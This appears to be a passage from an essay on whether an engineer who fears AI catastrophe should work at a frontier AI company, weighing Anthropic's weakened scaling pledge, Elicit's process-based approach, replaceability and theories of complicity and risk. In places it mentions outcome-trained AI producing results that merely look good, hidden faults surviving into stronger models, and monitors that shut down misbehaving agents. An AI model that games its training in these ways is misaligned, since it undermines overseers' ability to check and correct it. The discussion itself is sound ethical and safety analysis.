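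So the remaining promises apply only when Anthropic is far enough ahead to afford a delay or when everyone else is already being careful. They don't cover a close race against careless rivals, where the original pledge mattered most. Anthropic can reply that nobody would have kept the original pledge in such a race, and that it is better to admit this early. The original pledge also gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare a model dangerous, because it would then have had to stop work.

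One company's weaker safeguards can also lead another to weaken its own. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but each did so after incidents with its own models, and there is no evidence that either company's written policy persuaded the other.

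Anthropic seems to have helped make published safety frameworks normal, and some rivals have copied a safeguard that has real drawbacks. It did not get anyone else to accept a binding limit on how fast they build, and it gave up its own. It is still trying to influence governments. In June, Anthropic (2026) published policy recommendations, mainly for the US federal government, that include spending on society's ability to withstand biological and cyber attacks. Their effect will depend on what the government does with them.

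### Building products outside the frontier companies

An engineer who wants to build products doesn't have to do it at a company that trains frontier models. In 2022 James Brady, head of engineering at Ought, a small non-profit research lab, made this case in the essay *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*. Another writer had already argued that AI safety needed good engineers as well as researchers. Brady extended that argument to designers, product managers and web developers.

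Developers can train an AI on outcomes, rewarding whatever gets a good result, or they can train it to follow steps that people understand and can check. Ought feared that outcome-trained systems would learn to produce results that merely look good, especially on questions where people can't judge the answer. It wanted to show that AI could do difficult work in steps people can check. In 2023, Anthropic similarly suggested that training systems only on their methods might be the simplest way to deal with many safety problems.

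Ought built a research assistant called Elicit to try this out. A user asks a research question, and Elicit searches for papers, picks out the relevant ones and extracts their findings, with links to the passages it relied on so that the user can check the findings. Product builders matter here because checkable steps are useful only if busy people check them, which depends a great deal on how the software presents them. Ought also hoped that better tools for reasoning would help society make better decisions, including about AI.

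In 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Elicit took venture capital and sells subscriptions to researchers. The business has lasted, and it lets people use AI for research without having to trust every answer.

But it doesn't seem to have changed how developers train frontier models. The reasoning models that followed o1 learned largely from whether their final answers were correct, the kind of training Ought had warned about. Elicit also runs partly on frontier companies' models, so it sends them some revenue. For someone like the engineer, a job at Elicit would probably accelerate AI development much less than a job on a frontier company's chatbot. The job would also benefit safety only modestly, unless Elicit's methods spread to frontier companies.

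### Safety that sells, and trust a company hasn't earned

The objection raised against human-feedback training, that safety work makes AI products easier to sell, applies to all these benefits. A business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent lies or if strangers can manipulate it by email, so researchers who fix those faults remove a reason not to buy it.

The overlap can also help safety, since a model that deceives people less is a safer assistant for the researchers who will align its successor. The objection is strongest against work on faults that customers care about, because a company would pay for that work anyway. It hardly applies to research that might show a product is too dangerous to release. An engineer could therefore ask whether her employer would still fund the work if it made the product harder to sell.

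Critics also worry that the public will trust a company's safety researchers to protect it even if they can't stop a dangerous release. Employing respected researchers makes the company look careful, which can help it recruit idealistic engineers and persuade legislators that it needs no stricter rules.

Anthropic's scaling policy shows how this can happen. Between 2023 and early 2026, an engineer could join Anthropic partly because it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, and tell her friends so. Her reputation would have made the promise more credible to them, but Anthropic has since withdrawn it. The company had always described the policy as a living document, but people who heard about the promise from her would probably not have known that it could be withdrawn.

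A company can answer this by letting outsiders check its work. Anthropic says the outside experts it appoints to review its risk reports will be able to publish their disagreements, except for confidential details. It also commissions a yearly check on whether it has followed its policy, though not on whether following it made anything safer. These measures help only to the extent that the reviewers are independent, and Anthropic chooses them, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company. Employees can also help by being open about their own views, because it is much harder for a company to use a safety researcher's reputation when that researcher says publicly that the product may be dangerous.

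### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more radical objection in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones. A friend who understood this would refuse to give her the chalk.

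They think AI safety may work like the chalk. Suppose a serious failure, which they suggest defining as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. Suppose also that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, and that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. If people shouldn't do things they expect to make the world worse, they shouldn't provide the safety measures.

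Good safety work might prevent the failure altogether, but the philosophers argue that safety depends on fallible people and organisations. They also argue that each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. In an invented example, an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million. A measure that postpones the failure would then save lives on average only if it cut the chance of the later disaster below one in a thousand. The philosophers add that even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is very powerful.

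Others might reply that safety measures can make a failure less harmful as well as delay it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in part. They imagine handles fixed to the rock that help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. They don't object to ordinary measures to limit damage, unless those measures encourage people to build more powerful AI sooner.

Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. The philosophers describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be on the larger town. They respond that AI is less predictable, since an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

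That response points to the weakest part of their argument. Unlike a climber who falls without chalk and has to start again from the ground, AI developers would keep their chips, methods and trained models after an early disaster, and could carry on from where they were. If they did, withholding safety measures would have added an early disaster without preventing the later one. The argument works only if an early disaster would persuade several competing companies and countries to stop or slow down a great deal.

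The comparison is still useful for judging particular jobs. A monitoring system that shuts down an agent when it misbehaves is more like the handles. Training that removes embarrassing behaviour without fixing its cause is closer to the chalk, because it makes the next release look safe enough to ship while a hidden fault remains and carries over into a stronger model.

### How much safety is worth a day of acceleration?

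A rough calculation can compare the safety benefits of this work with the harm from speeding up AI. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying dangerous AI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A one-day delay would then lower it by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 36,500. Work that brings dangerous AI one day nearer would have to lower the risk by more than that to be worthwhile.

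The general rule is

$$\text{risk reduction needed} = \frac{\text{value of a year's delay} \times \text{days brought nearer}}{365}$$

where both the risk reduction and the value of the delay are in percentage points. Suppose next that 1,000 additional people doing hands-on safety work would together lower the risk by two points. Each of them would contribute 0.002 points on average. The table keeps that contribution fixed and changes the other inputs, all of which are invented.

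| Value of a year's delay (points) | Days brought nearer | Reduction needed (points) | Is 0.002 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0027 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0068 | No |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0005 | Yes |

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of five, and much smaller changes can reverse the answer. Someone who thinks delay mostly builds a dangerous overhang of chips might value it at zero or less, in which case even a job with no safety benefit passes. Someone who expects a year's delay to allow time for an enforced international agreement might value it at five points or more.

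The engineer with the chatbot offer would speed up AI development only slightly. If she speeds it up by three hours, and a year's delay would lower the risk by one point, she needs to lower the risk by only about 0.0003 points to compensate. But if her features do nothing for safety, she won't achieve even that. She could make AI less safe if her job earns the company's brand trust it doesn't deserve, or helps a hidden fault survive into a stronger model.

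She also has to compare the job with what she would do otherwise. Suppose a safety role at a frontier company would let her lower the risk by 0.005 points but would also bring dangerous AI one day nearer. If a year's delay is worth one point, the net gain is about 0.002 points, so the role passes the test. But if she could lower the risk by 0.004 points at an independent evaluator without speeding anything up, she should work there instead.

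## What moral rule would the work break?

The engineer's second friend thinks the frontier job is wrong even if it comes out ahead of the evaluator in percentage points. The friend's principle, "nobody should help build something that may kill everyone", could be a rule against causing harm, against joining in a wrong that others commit, or against exposing people to grave risks they haven't accepted, and these rules forbid different jobs.

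Three people at the same frontier company might all think AI could cause a catastrophe. A training engineer makes each new model larger and more capable. A salesperson signs up businesses to use the finished product. An alignment researcher develops methods that the company uses in the models it releases. The role of the engineer with the chatbot offer would be somewhere between those of the training engineer and the salesperson.

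### Causing harm and letting it happen

Most deontologists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this with a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. In one version, the driver hears that a stranger also needs rescuing but doesn't stop, and the stranger dies. In another, the stranger lies trapped on the only road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Foot thought the driver may carry on in the first version but not in the second, although carrying on would save five people and leave one dead in both.

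This explains why the friend isn't moved by the argument that the engineer could have prevented a disaster from inside the company. If the engineer stays away and a disaster follows, she has at most allowed it, but she may have done the harm herself if she built the model that caused it.

But the training engineer wouldn't run anyone over herself. Her managers decide whether to release the model, and other people decide how to use it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a second person freely chooses to do harm, we normally trace the harm back only to that choice. So if a terrorist uses the model to design a plague, we would trace the deaths to the terrorist, who used a tool the engineer supplied. If a badly trained model seizes control of something dangerous on its own, no second person has chosen to do harm, and the engineer is more like a builder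 whose dam bursts. The rule therefore counts more heavily against her if she fears AI that escapes human control than if she fears misuse.

The rule hardly applies to the salesperson, because her customers' payments only help fund what other people later decide to build. The alignment researcher would break the rule only if the company used her work to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back.

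Many deontologists also distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, but not to aim at the harm or use it as a means. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. In *Doing Harm Through Law?* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill used this distinction to defend people who take morally dubious jobs to give away much of their pay. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs needs the patient to die, but a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early doesn't need the civilians nearby to die and would be glad if they escaped. MacAskill thinks a lawyer who helps a drug company suppress cheap generic medicines can be like the pilot, if she would take an equally well-paid job that harmed nobody.

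All three people at the AI company pass this test easily, since each would prefer the models to be safe. But Foot warned against convenient descriptions of what people intend. She imagined cavers trapped behind a companion who is stuck in the exit. It would be absurd for them to blow him up and then claim that they meant only to clear the way. The training engineer who says she intends a more capable model, not a more dangerous one, has a better case than the cavers because her model may turn out to be safe, while the explosion would certainly kill the man.

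If every well-meaning person passes a test, the verdict depends mostly on whether the good is large enough. MacAskill accepts that harm we cause counts for more than an equal benefit, so it would be wrong to bomb a factory if that killed 100 civilians and saved 101. The safety role in the last section's example did about 1.8 times as much good as harm, so it is acceptable if the two count equally and unacceptable if harm counts double. Nobody has a principled way of choosing how much weight to give harm.

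The alignment researcher also has a defence that the surgeon and the pilot lack. Those two sacrifice some people to save others, but an AI catastrophe would threaten everybody. If her work lowers the overall risk, she makes nearly everyone safer without sacrificing anyone. The training engineer can use this defence only if she can show that more capable models from this company make people safer, which is much harder.

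The biggest problem for the rule is that its standard examples involve near-certain deaths, while these workers each add a small chance of disaster. A strict rule needs a threshold below which a chance of doing harm is acceptable. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such thresholds give incoherent advice, because acts that are each acceptable alone can be unacceptable together. For example, the rule might forbid anyone to raise the risk of catastrophe by a full percentage point. If a company's 5,000 employees each raise it by 0.001 points, they all follow the rule but together raise the risk by five points.

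### Joining in a wrong

Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) partly to deal with cases like that of those 5,000 employees. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. More than a thousand bombers took part, so the city would have burned almost as badly without any one crew. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable, because someone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their own part makes.

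This still applies to the salesperson, even though one contract adds little to the next training run, because she means to do her part in the company's business, and building stronger models is a large part of that business. The same is true of the training engineer and of the chatbot engineer, who could otherwise have pointed to the tiny figures in the last section.

It's less clear which project the alignment researcher has joined. If her job is to make each model fit for release, she is working on the same project as everyone else. If her job is to find out whether the models are dangerous and say so, she may be working on a partly different one. How her managers responded the last time her results were unwelcome is better evidence of which job she has than her contract, which won't settle the question.

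Kutz's principle applies less clearly to AI than to Dresden, though. The crews meant to destroy much of a city, whereas AI companies mean to make useful products and may cause destruction by accident. Complicity also requires a wrong, so if the company does nothing wrong by building frontier models, nobody is complicit, however closely they take part. The friend would still have to say what the company does wrong, and the most plausible answer is that it risks everyone's lives.

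Kutz's rule treats the salesperson and the training engineer much alike, which many people will find too harsh on the salesperson. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), make complicity a matter of degree. They ask how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping (did they act freely, and did they know both that they were contributing and that the thing was wrong?), how much they contributed, and whether they shared the wrongdoers' purpose. In schematic form,

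$$\text{blameworthiness} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

where R is responsibility, B the badness of the wrong, C the contribution and S the shared purpose. Someone who could not have known what she was helping with has an R of zero and isn't blameworthy at all. A person who shares the purpose is blameworthy even for a trivial contribution.

Lepora and Goodin pay close attention to whether the wrong could have happened without the contribution. A training engineer with a rare skill might be essential to a particular model, while a single salesperson rarely is. The alignment researcher could contribute a great deal to the wrong if the company can't release its models without her methods, even though she dislikes the race.

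Applying this formula to AI is a problem because B can be very large. If the wrong is helping to cause human extinction, even a minute C makes someone seriously blameworthy, including a subscriber who pays for a chatbot. The formula distinguishes well enough between people at the same company, but it doesn't set a threshold below which complicity is too slight to matter.

Lepora and Goodin don't give the friend a firm rule against the work, either. They think complicity always counts against an act, but that people should sometimes accept it for the good they can do. Lepora had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and one of the book's cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994. Leaders of the genocide had fled there, and they controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of the charity withdrew that November because it thought it was strengthening killers. Other sections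 stayed longer because refugees would have died without them. An alignment researcher who believes her company is reckless faces a similar choice, although she can only estimate how many people her research protects, while the aid workers could see their patients.

Supporters and opponents of AI work both cite cases from Nazi Germany. *What Deontological Bars?* mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their average coworker. Scott Alexander concluded that people who work with the less irresponsible AI companies aren't breaking a moral rule, because the norm against supporting such companies has already collapsed. He also noticed that the same reasoning would excuse the guard.

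Complicity theory explains the guard's case better than Alexander's norm does. The guard personally commits brutal acts in a place that exists for that purpose, and few AI workers do anything comparable. MacAskill prefers the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to harmful jobs has to explain why we admire Schindler. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, so his example does little to justify a training engineer who works hard to make the next model more capable. It would better fit someone inside the company who slowed dangerous work down.

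### Risks that nobody agreed to

The friend could say more simply that the company is putting people's lives at risk without asking them. On this view, the wrong doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening. If someone points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire.

Some AI workers describe their own industry in ways that make this rule hard to dismiss. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most people would expect to be asked before anyone exposed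 them to a risk of that size.

A strict version of the rule would forbid driving. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 8 million chance of ending in a death, and the person killed may be a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way round this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads, and the law requires drivers to have licences and insurance. The legal scholar George Fletcher had made the related point in 1972 that drivers put each other at similar risk, whereas a plane that crashes into a house harms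 someone who posed no comparable danger to the pilot.

Frontier AI looks more like the plane. People outside the industry don't impose a similar risk on its staff, they can't opt out, and no insurer could compensate them for extinction. They may well gain from new medicines and cheaper services, but the trade-off is much better for some than for others. A dying patient might gladly accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a faster cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old with decades to lose might not.

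Requiring everyone's consent can't be right, since one refusal would block any new technology. The usual substitute is a decision by a legitimate government. But the new laws in California, New York and the EU don't specify how much catastrophic risk the public accepts. A defender of the companies can reply that nobody has consented to the alternatives either, including a world where less careful developers build advanced AI first.

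It is also unclear how to judge the size of one worker's share. Suppose the training engineer brings dangerous AI one day nearer, a year's delay again lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Leaving aside any good she does, she adds a 1 in 36,500 chance of death for each person alive, about the same as the risk of dying while driving 2,300 miles in the United States. That is a small risk for any one person, but across 8 billion people it adds up to about 220,000 expected deaths.

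Many deontologists think an act has to be justifiable to each person it affects, and they distrust adding up small losses across a crowd. So they won't let a surgeon kill one patient to spare a million people a headache. But here the same view makes them lenient, because it disregards the number of people harmed, which is what makes an AI catastrophe so much worse than a car crash. To condemn the training engineer, they have to either add up risks across people, as consequentialists do, or judge the company as a whole and then hold her responsible as a participant. The second option seems more promising, and it needs something like Kutz's principle.

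The alignment researcher again has the best defence. A town that chlorinates its water exposes residents to slight risks from the chemical, without asking each of them first, to protect them from much worse diseases. If her research makes everyone safer overall, she can defend it in the same way. The training engineer may claim that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer too, but her claim rests on a theory about how companies will behave in a race, without the century of evidence that supports chlorination.

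### Where the verdicts differ

| Rule | Training engineer | Salesperson | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't cause harm | Breaks it if the model itself does the harm; doubtful if someone misuses it | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless her work lets out a dangerous model |
| Don't join in a collective wrong (Kutz) | Breaks it if the company's project is wrong | Breaks it on the same condition | Depends on what her managers use her for |
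| Limit complicity, by degree (Lepora and Goodin) | Heavily complicit | Slightly complicit | Possibly heavily complicit, but with the strongest justification |
| Don't impose grave risks without consent | Breaks it, unless stronger models at this company make people safer | Breaks it only if very small shares count | Keeps it if she lowers the risk for everyone |

The friend who wants to condemn the chatbot job needs Kutz's rule, or one like it, because the engineer herself adds so little risk. If the engineer accepts that rule, she can't defend the job by pointing to her small effect. She would have to argue that the company's project as a whole isn't wrong, perhaps because a world without it would be more dangerous.

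Someone who relies only on the rule against causing harm would let her take the job and would worry mainly about the training engineer. None of the rules treats all work at a frontier AI company as the same kind of act unless it includes a judgment of the company as a whole. A campaigner who tells everyone at these companies to resign therefore needs an argument about the companies as well as the jobs.

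### Does it matter what the worker believes?

So far all three workers have shared the fear of catastrophe. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that this fear matters a great deal. Nobody thinks there is a bar against helping a company that uses AI to help puppies. The supposed bar applies to frontier companies only because they might cause enormous harm, so a worker breaks it only if they believe their company has a fairly high chance of doing so. Otherwise, the reply argues, the rule is really a form of consequentialism, since it condemns people for results they didn't expect.

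The author applies the same test to campaigners. Someone who organises a peaceful protest that turns violent has broken a rule against violence only if they thought violence was likely. On this view, critics who think an AI worker is wrong about the danger should say so, instead of accusing the worker of breaking a rule that depends on the critics' own beliefs.

One commenter objected that rules exist to override people's own judgement. A rule coordinates people who disagree, so it has to bind even those who think it is wrong in a particular case. The author answered that a single rule can mention intent. If a host forbids guests to break glasses on purpose, a guest who drops one by accident has not broken the rule.

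That answer works for rules about intentional damage but not for rules about danger. A host may also forbid juggling with the glasses, and a guest who is sure of his skill breaks that rule as soon as he starts. Drunk-driving laws likewise apply to drivers who sincerely feel fine, because drunk drivers are bad judges of how drunk they are. If the ban on AI work is a rule against imposing grave risks, it should probably work the same way, and a worker's confidence in the company won't be enough to satisfy it.

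A prohibition that depends entirely on what people actually believe would also, oddly, be strictest at the companies whose staff worry most, and it would reward people for not thinking about the danger. According to Fortune, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior employees are more concerned. An equally capable engineer at another company who has never looked into the subject would be free to do the same work.

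*Deontology for Consequentialists* explains that a deontologist may judge an act by what the agent believed or by what it would have been reasonable for the agent to believe. The second standard is a middle position, which excuses a mistake that a careful person could have made but not a refusal to consider the arguments. By that standard, a worker who has read the arguments and sides with Yann LeCun may be wrong without having broken the rule, but a worker who shares LeCun's conclusion because it suits them has no such excuse.

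The beliefs that matter are also more specific than "AI is dangerous". Hubinger can think AI may well kill everyone and still think Anthropic makes that less likely. Samin, a critic of the company, writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think having it at the frontier is good for the world, though they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are mistaken, but according to the 2026 reply, they break no moral rule if they sincerely believe it.

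Someone who worked on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that he thought his work reduced the risk from AI on balance, but that there was "around a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake". He wrote this in the discussion that followed *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a June 2025 piece in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superhuman AI, urged people to state their fears openly. The commenter is very probably Drake Thomas, since one reply calls him Drake and Thomas's forum profile said that he was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main training run, as of October 2024.

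The 25% is his estimate of the chance that his own work does the world immense harm rather than good, not the chance that AI kills everyone. Someone who looks only at outcomes could accept those odds. If the work does good in the other 75% of cases, it comes out ahead on average as long as the harm is less than three times the benefit.

Whether a moral rule forbids the work depends on the rule. Thomas doesn't intend the harm and thinks it unlikely, so a rule against intended or probable harm would let him continue. But the 2026 reply refers to a "relatively high chance" of great harm without giving a number, and one in four could easily qualify. The rule against imposing grave risks counts even more strongly against his work, because he accepts those odds on behalf of people who have no say in his choice. A surgeon may offer an operation with a one in four chance of disaster, but needs the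 patient's agreement before performing it. Thomas does deserve credit for stating the number, because other people can then dispute it.

### Negligence, and who is to blame

In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, where the 25% figure appeared, Thomas argued that taking a job at an AI company usually isn't a deontological violation, because most employees don't think their work causes the harm critics fear. Another participant replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. On this view, people who worked hard to elect a politician who seemed principled but then caused thousands of deaths have some duty to help repair the damage, as do employees who discover that their company has been cheating its customers.

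These examples show only that an honest mistake can leave someone with duties afterwards, which is less than the participant wanted. Most of us wouldn't say the campaigner did wrong by supporting the politician. And if the worker's mistake leads to extinction, nobody will be left to repair the harm, so any duties the worker has must come before then.

That makes negligence the stronger charge. Thomas accepted that critics could reasonably accuse many workers at major AI companies of something like negligence, and that this could be a serious moral failing. He compared it to a failure most people would commit by default. A critic answered that most people never get the chance, because they don't take jobs with so much power over others. The critic's argument is stronger, because we expect more care from an airline pilot than from a passenger. A pilot who skips the safety checks isn't excused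 because most passengers would have skipped them too.

This kind of due diligence needn't take over someone's life. The duty not to kill people requires anyone doing something dangerous to take reasonable precautions or stop, but it doesn't require anyone to spend every day reducing the risk of an accident. An AI worker could read the strongest criticisms of the employer, find out what it lobbies for, decide in advance what would be a reason to leave, and object openly when its leaders oppose rules the worker thinks necessary. A training engineer with access to unreleased models should do more of this than the salesperson, because the engineer can see more and has more influence.

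Whether the work breaks a moral rule is a separate question from whether the worker is a bad person. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in the same discussion, wanted people to call those who build dangerous AI evil. Another participant thought AI company staff were committing an atrocity and that an international body might reasonably prosecute them, but refused to call them evil people. A participant who did alignment work at OpenAI said he had taken the job because he took the risk seriously, and he objected to comparisons with Nazis.

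In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T.M. Scanlon argues that people's reasons for acting usually affect whether we should blame them more than whether the act was permissible. An engineer whose managers hid alarming test results from her may do something she shouldn't without deserving blame for it. A salesperson who expects the company to kill everyone and stays for the bonus deserves blame even if the company turns out to make the world safer.

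This suggests that the 2026 reply is more convincing about blame than about wrongness. The reply is mainly about people accusing others, and it is unfair to accuse someone of knowingly helping to end the world when they expect to help save it. But a person deciding whether to take a job wants to know whether she should take it, rather than whether she will deserve blame, and her current belief that the job is safe can't settle that. The engineer with the chatbot offer already believes the technology could kill everyone, so even under the most lenient version of the belief test, she still has to ask whether this company makes that more likely.

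## Does it matter that someone else would do the work anyway?

Suppose the engineer concludes that the company does make a catastrophe more likely. The recruiter can still reply that hundreds of people have applied for the chatbot job, and that if she turns it down, one of them will write much the same features. She would give up a good salary without changing the chatbot. Frontier companies defend themselves similarly, arguing that a rival would build the next model if they didn't.

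### The chemist and his rival

Philosophers often discuss this argument through an example from Bernard Williams's essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the research will continue, and the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue it with more zeal. If George takes the job and works without enthusiasm, the world will probably end up with fewer chemical weapons.

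A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who judges outcomes by how well people's lives go, would tell George to accept. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He accepted the prediction about the rival but objected that, under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the rival would do as for what George does himself. Opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions George has built his life on, and a utilitarian would have him drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful. Williams saw this as an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and what that person cares about most.

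Williams didn't think integrity settles every case. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen of the prisoners if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, and complained only that utilitarians find the answer too easy. Jim can see the people he would save, whereas George can only guess how hard another man would work over several years, and the engineer has no better evidence about her replacement.

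An obvious objection is that George puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams replied in a later essay that someone who refuses because of what the weapons do to people is thinking about those people, and needn't be thinking about his own purity at all. That seems right about George's motives, but it doesn't help anyone who dies because the rival worked harder than George would have.

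### Careers that leave nobody worse off

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses the recruiter's argument to defend some careers usually considered unethical. He starts with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. He imagines an altruistic graduate, Sophie, who works as an engineer for a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her pay. The company would emit about as much carbon dioxide with another engineer in her place, and perhaps more, since she cares about emissions and the typical applicant doesn't. So nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people, if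 they understood the situation, would all tell Sophie to take the job.

This defence works better for AI than for many other careers. MacAskill accepts that a financial trader differs from Sophie, because the trader would make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. Some of those people could complain that she made them worse off. But an AI catastrophe, like climate change, threatens everyone. If the chatbot engineer adds no more to the danger than her replacement would have, and also gives money to safety research, it's hard to find anyone she has harmed.

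She might even do less harm than her replacement. MacAskill suggests that his drug-company lawyer could persuade her firm to protect its public image by dropping the cases that would hurt the poor most. Similarly, a product engineer could press her managers to delay a feature that is easy to misuse.

MacAskill had two replies to Williams. Many young people haven't formed any deep commitment against the industry they are thinking of joining, so joining it can't violate their integrity. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. Someone who dislikes oil companies because she cares about the climate may discover that she could do more for the climate by working at one. MacAskill thinks integrity would then require her to revise her feelings about oil companies. His example is Friedrich Engels, who spent years working at his family's capitalist firm, hated it, and used the money to support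 Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing the work would have.

Engels put up with an unpleasant job for a cause, but his office work did almost nothing to strengthen capitalism as a whole, while George would be developing the weapons he opposes. Someone who fears powerful AI and trains frontier models is close to George. The chatbot engineer is closer to Engels, especially if she gives away much of her pay, though her features help fund the next training run.

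MacAskill limits his defence to what he calls morally controversial careers, such as those in oil, arms and some kinds of finance. He excludes "reprehensible" ones, such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers. He thinks morally sensitive people could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that anyone who did it for charity would give charity a bad name. He also thinks there are much stronger moral reasons against these careers that have nothing to do with outcomes.

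*If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argues that the claim "someone else would do it anyway" has no moral limit by itself and could justify anything from drug dealing to dropping a nuclear bomb. People who do terrible things often think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, for example, paid for houses, schools and health centres. Reputation doesn't separate banking from drug trafficking either, since many people came to despise bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, while some communities admire drug traffickers.

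In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer boundary, under which reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. A banker may contribute to harm indirectly, but the fault may lie more with the financial system than with any one person in it, so it's reasonable to ask what would have happened without her. The post's author replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him. Together the doses are fatal, and each man's job still seems reprehensible.

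The example shows that a job can be worse than controversial even if its contribution is small and indirect. It doesn't show that the engineer is acting wrongly, because the poisoners all want their victim dead, while AI staff don't want a catastrophe. But if a frontier company violates people's rights by risking their lives without their agreement, as some deontologists would say, at least the training engineer would be on the wrong side of Chappell's boundary. The recruiter's argument can help only someone who has already decided that the work isn't wrong in itself.

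### Working out the difference one person makes

Even if only outcomes matter, someone else might do the job worse, or nobody might do it at all. A simple formula for the effect of accepting an offer, compared with declining it, is

$$E = vY - p\,vN$$

where E is the effect of accepting, Y is your output in the job, N is the next candidate's output, v is the value of one unit of that work, and p is the probability that the company fills the post if you decline. If the work is harmful, v is negative.

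Suppose one unit of the training engineer's work brings dangerous AI one hour closer, which counts as −1. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Situation | Y | N | p | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is no better than the next candidate, who would certainly get the job | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| She is better than the next candidate, who would certainly get the job | 12 | 10 | 1 | −2 |
| She is better, and the company might leave the post empty | 12 | 10 | 0.9 | −3 |
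| She would do less than a keen rival, as George would | 8 | 12 | 1 | +4 |

The first row shows the case the recruiter describes. In the third, the engineer would produce 12 units, while without her the company could expect 90% of 10, or 9 units. By taking the job, she brings dangerous AI three hours nearer. If she were only as good as the next candidate, she would bring it one hour nearer. Her greater skill therefore makes it worse for her to take the job if the work is harmful. This weakens the recruiter's argument, since the recruiter presumably chose her because she was the best applicant.

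George's situation, in the last row, is the only one in which accepting the job does good. It must be rare, because companies try not to hire the person who will achieve least. An engineer who deliberately slowed dangerous work would also have to deceive her employer, probably for years, and would lose the job if anyone noticed.

The formula still leaves out what the two candidates would do otherwise. With those corrections it becomes

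$$E = vY - p\,vN - a + p\,b$$

where a is the difference you would make if you declined, and b is the difference the next candidate would make if you took the job and he had to do something else. The probability p appears before b because your decision changes his work only if the company would have hired him.

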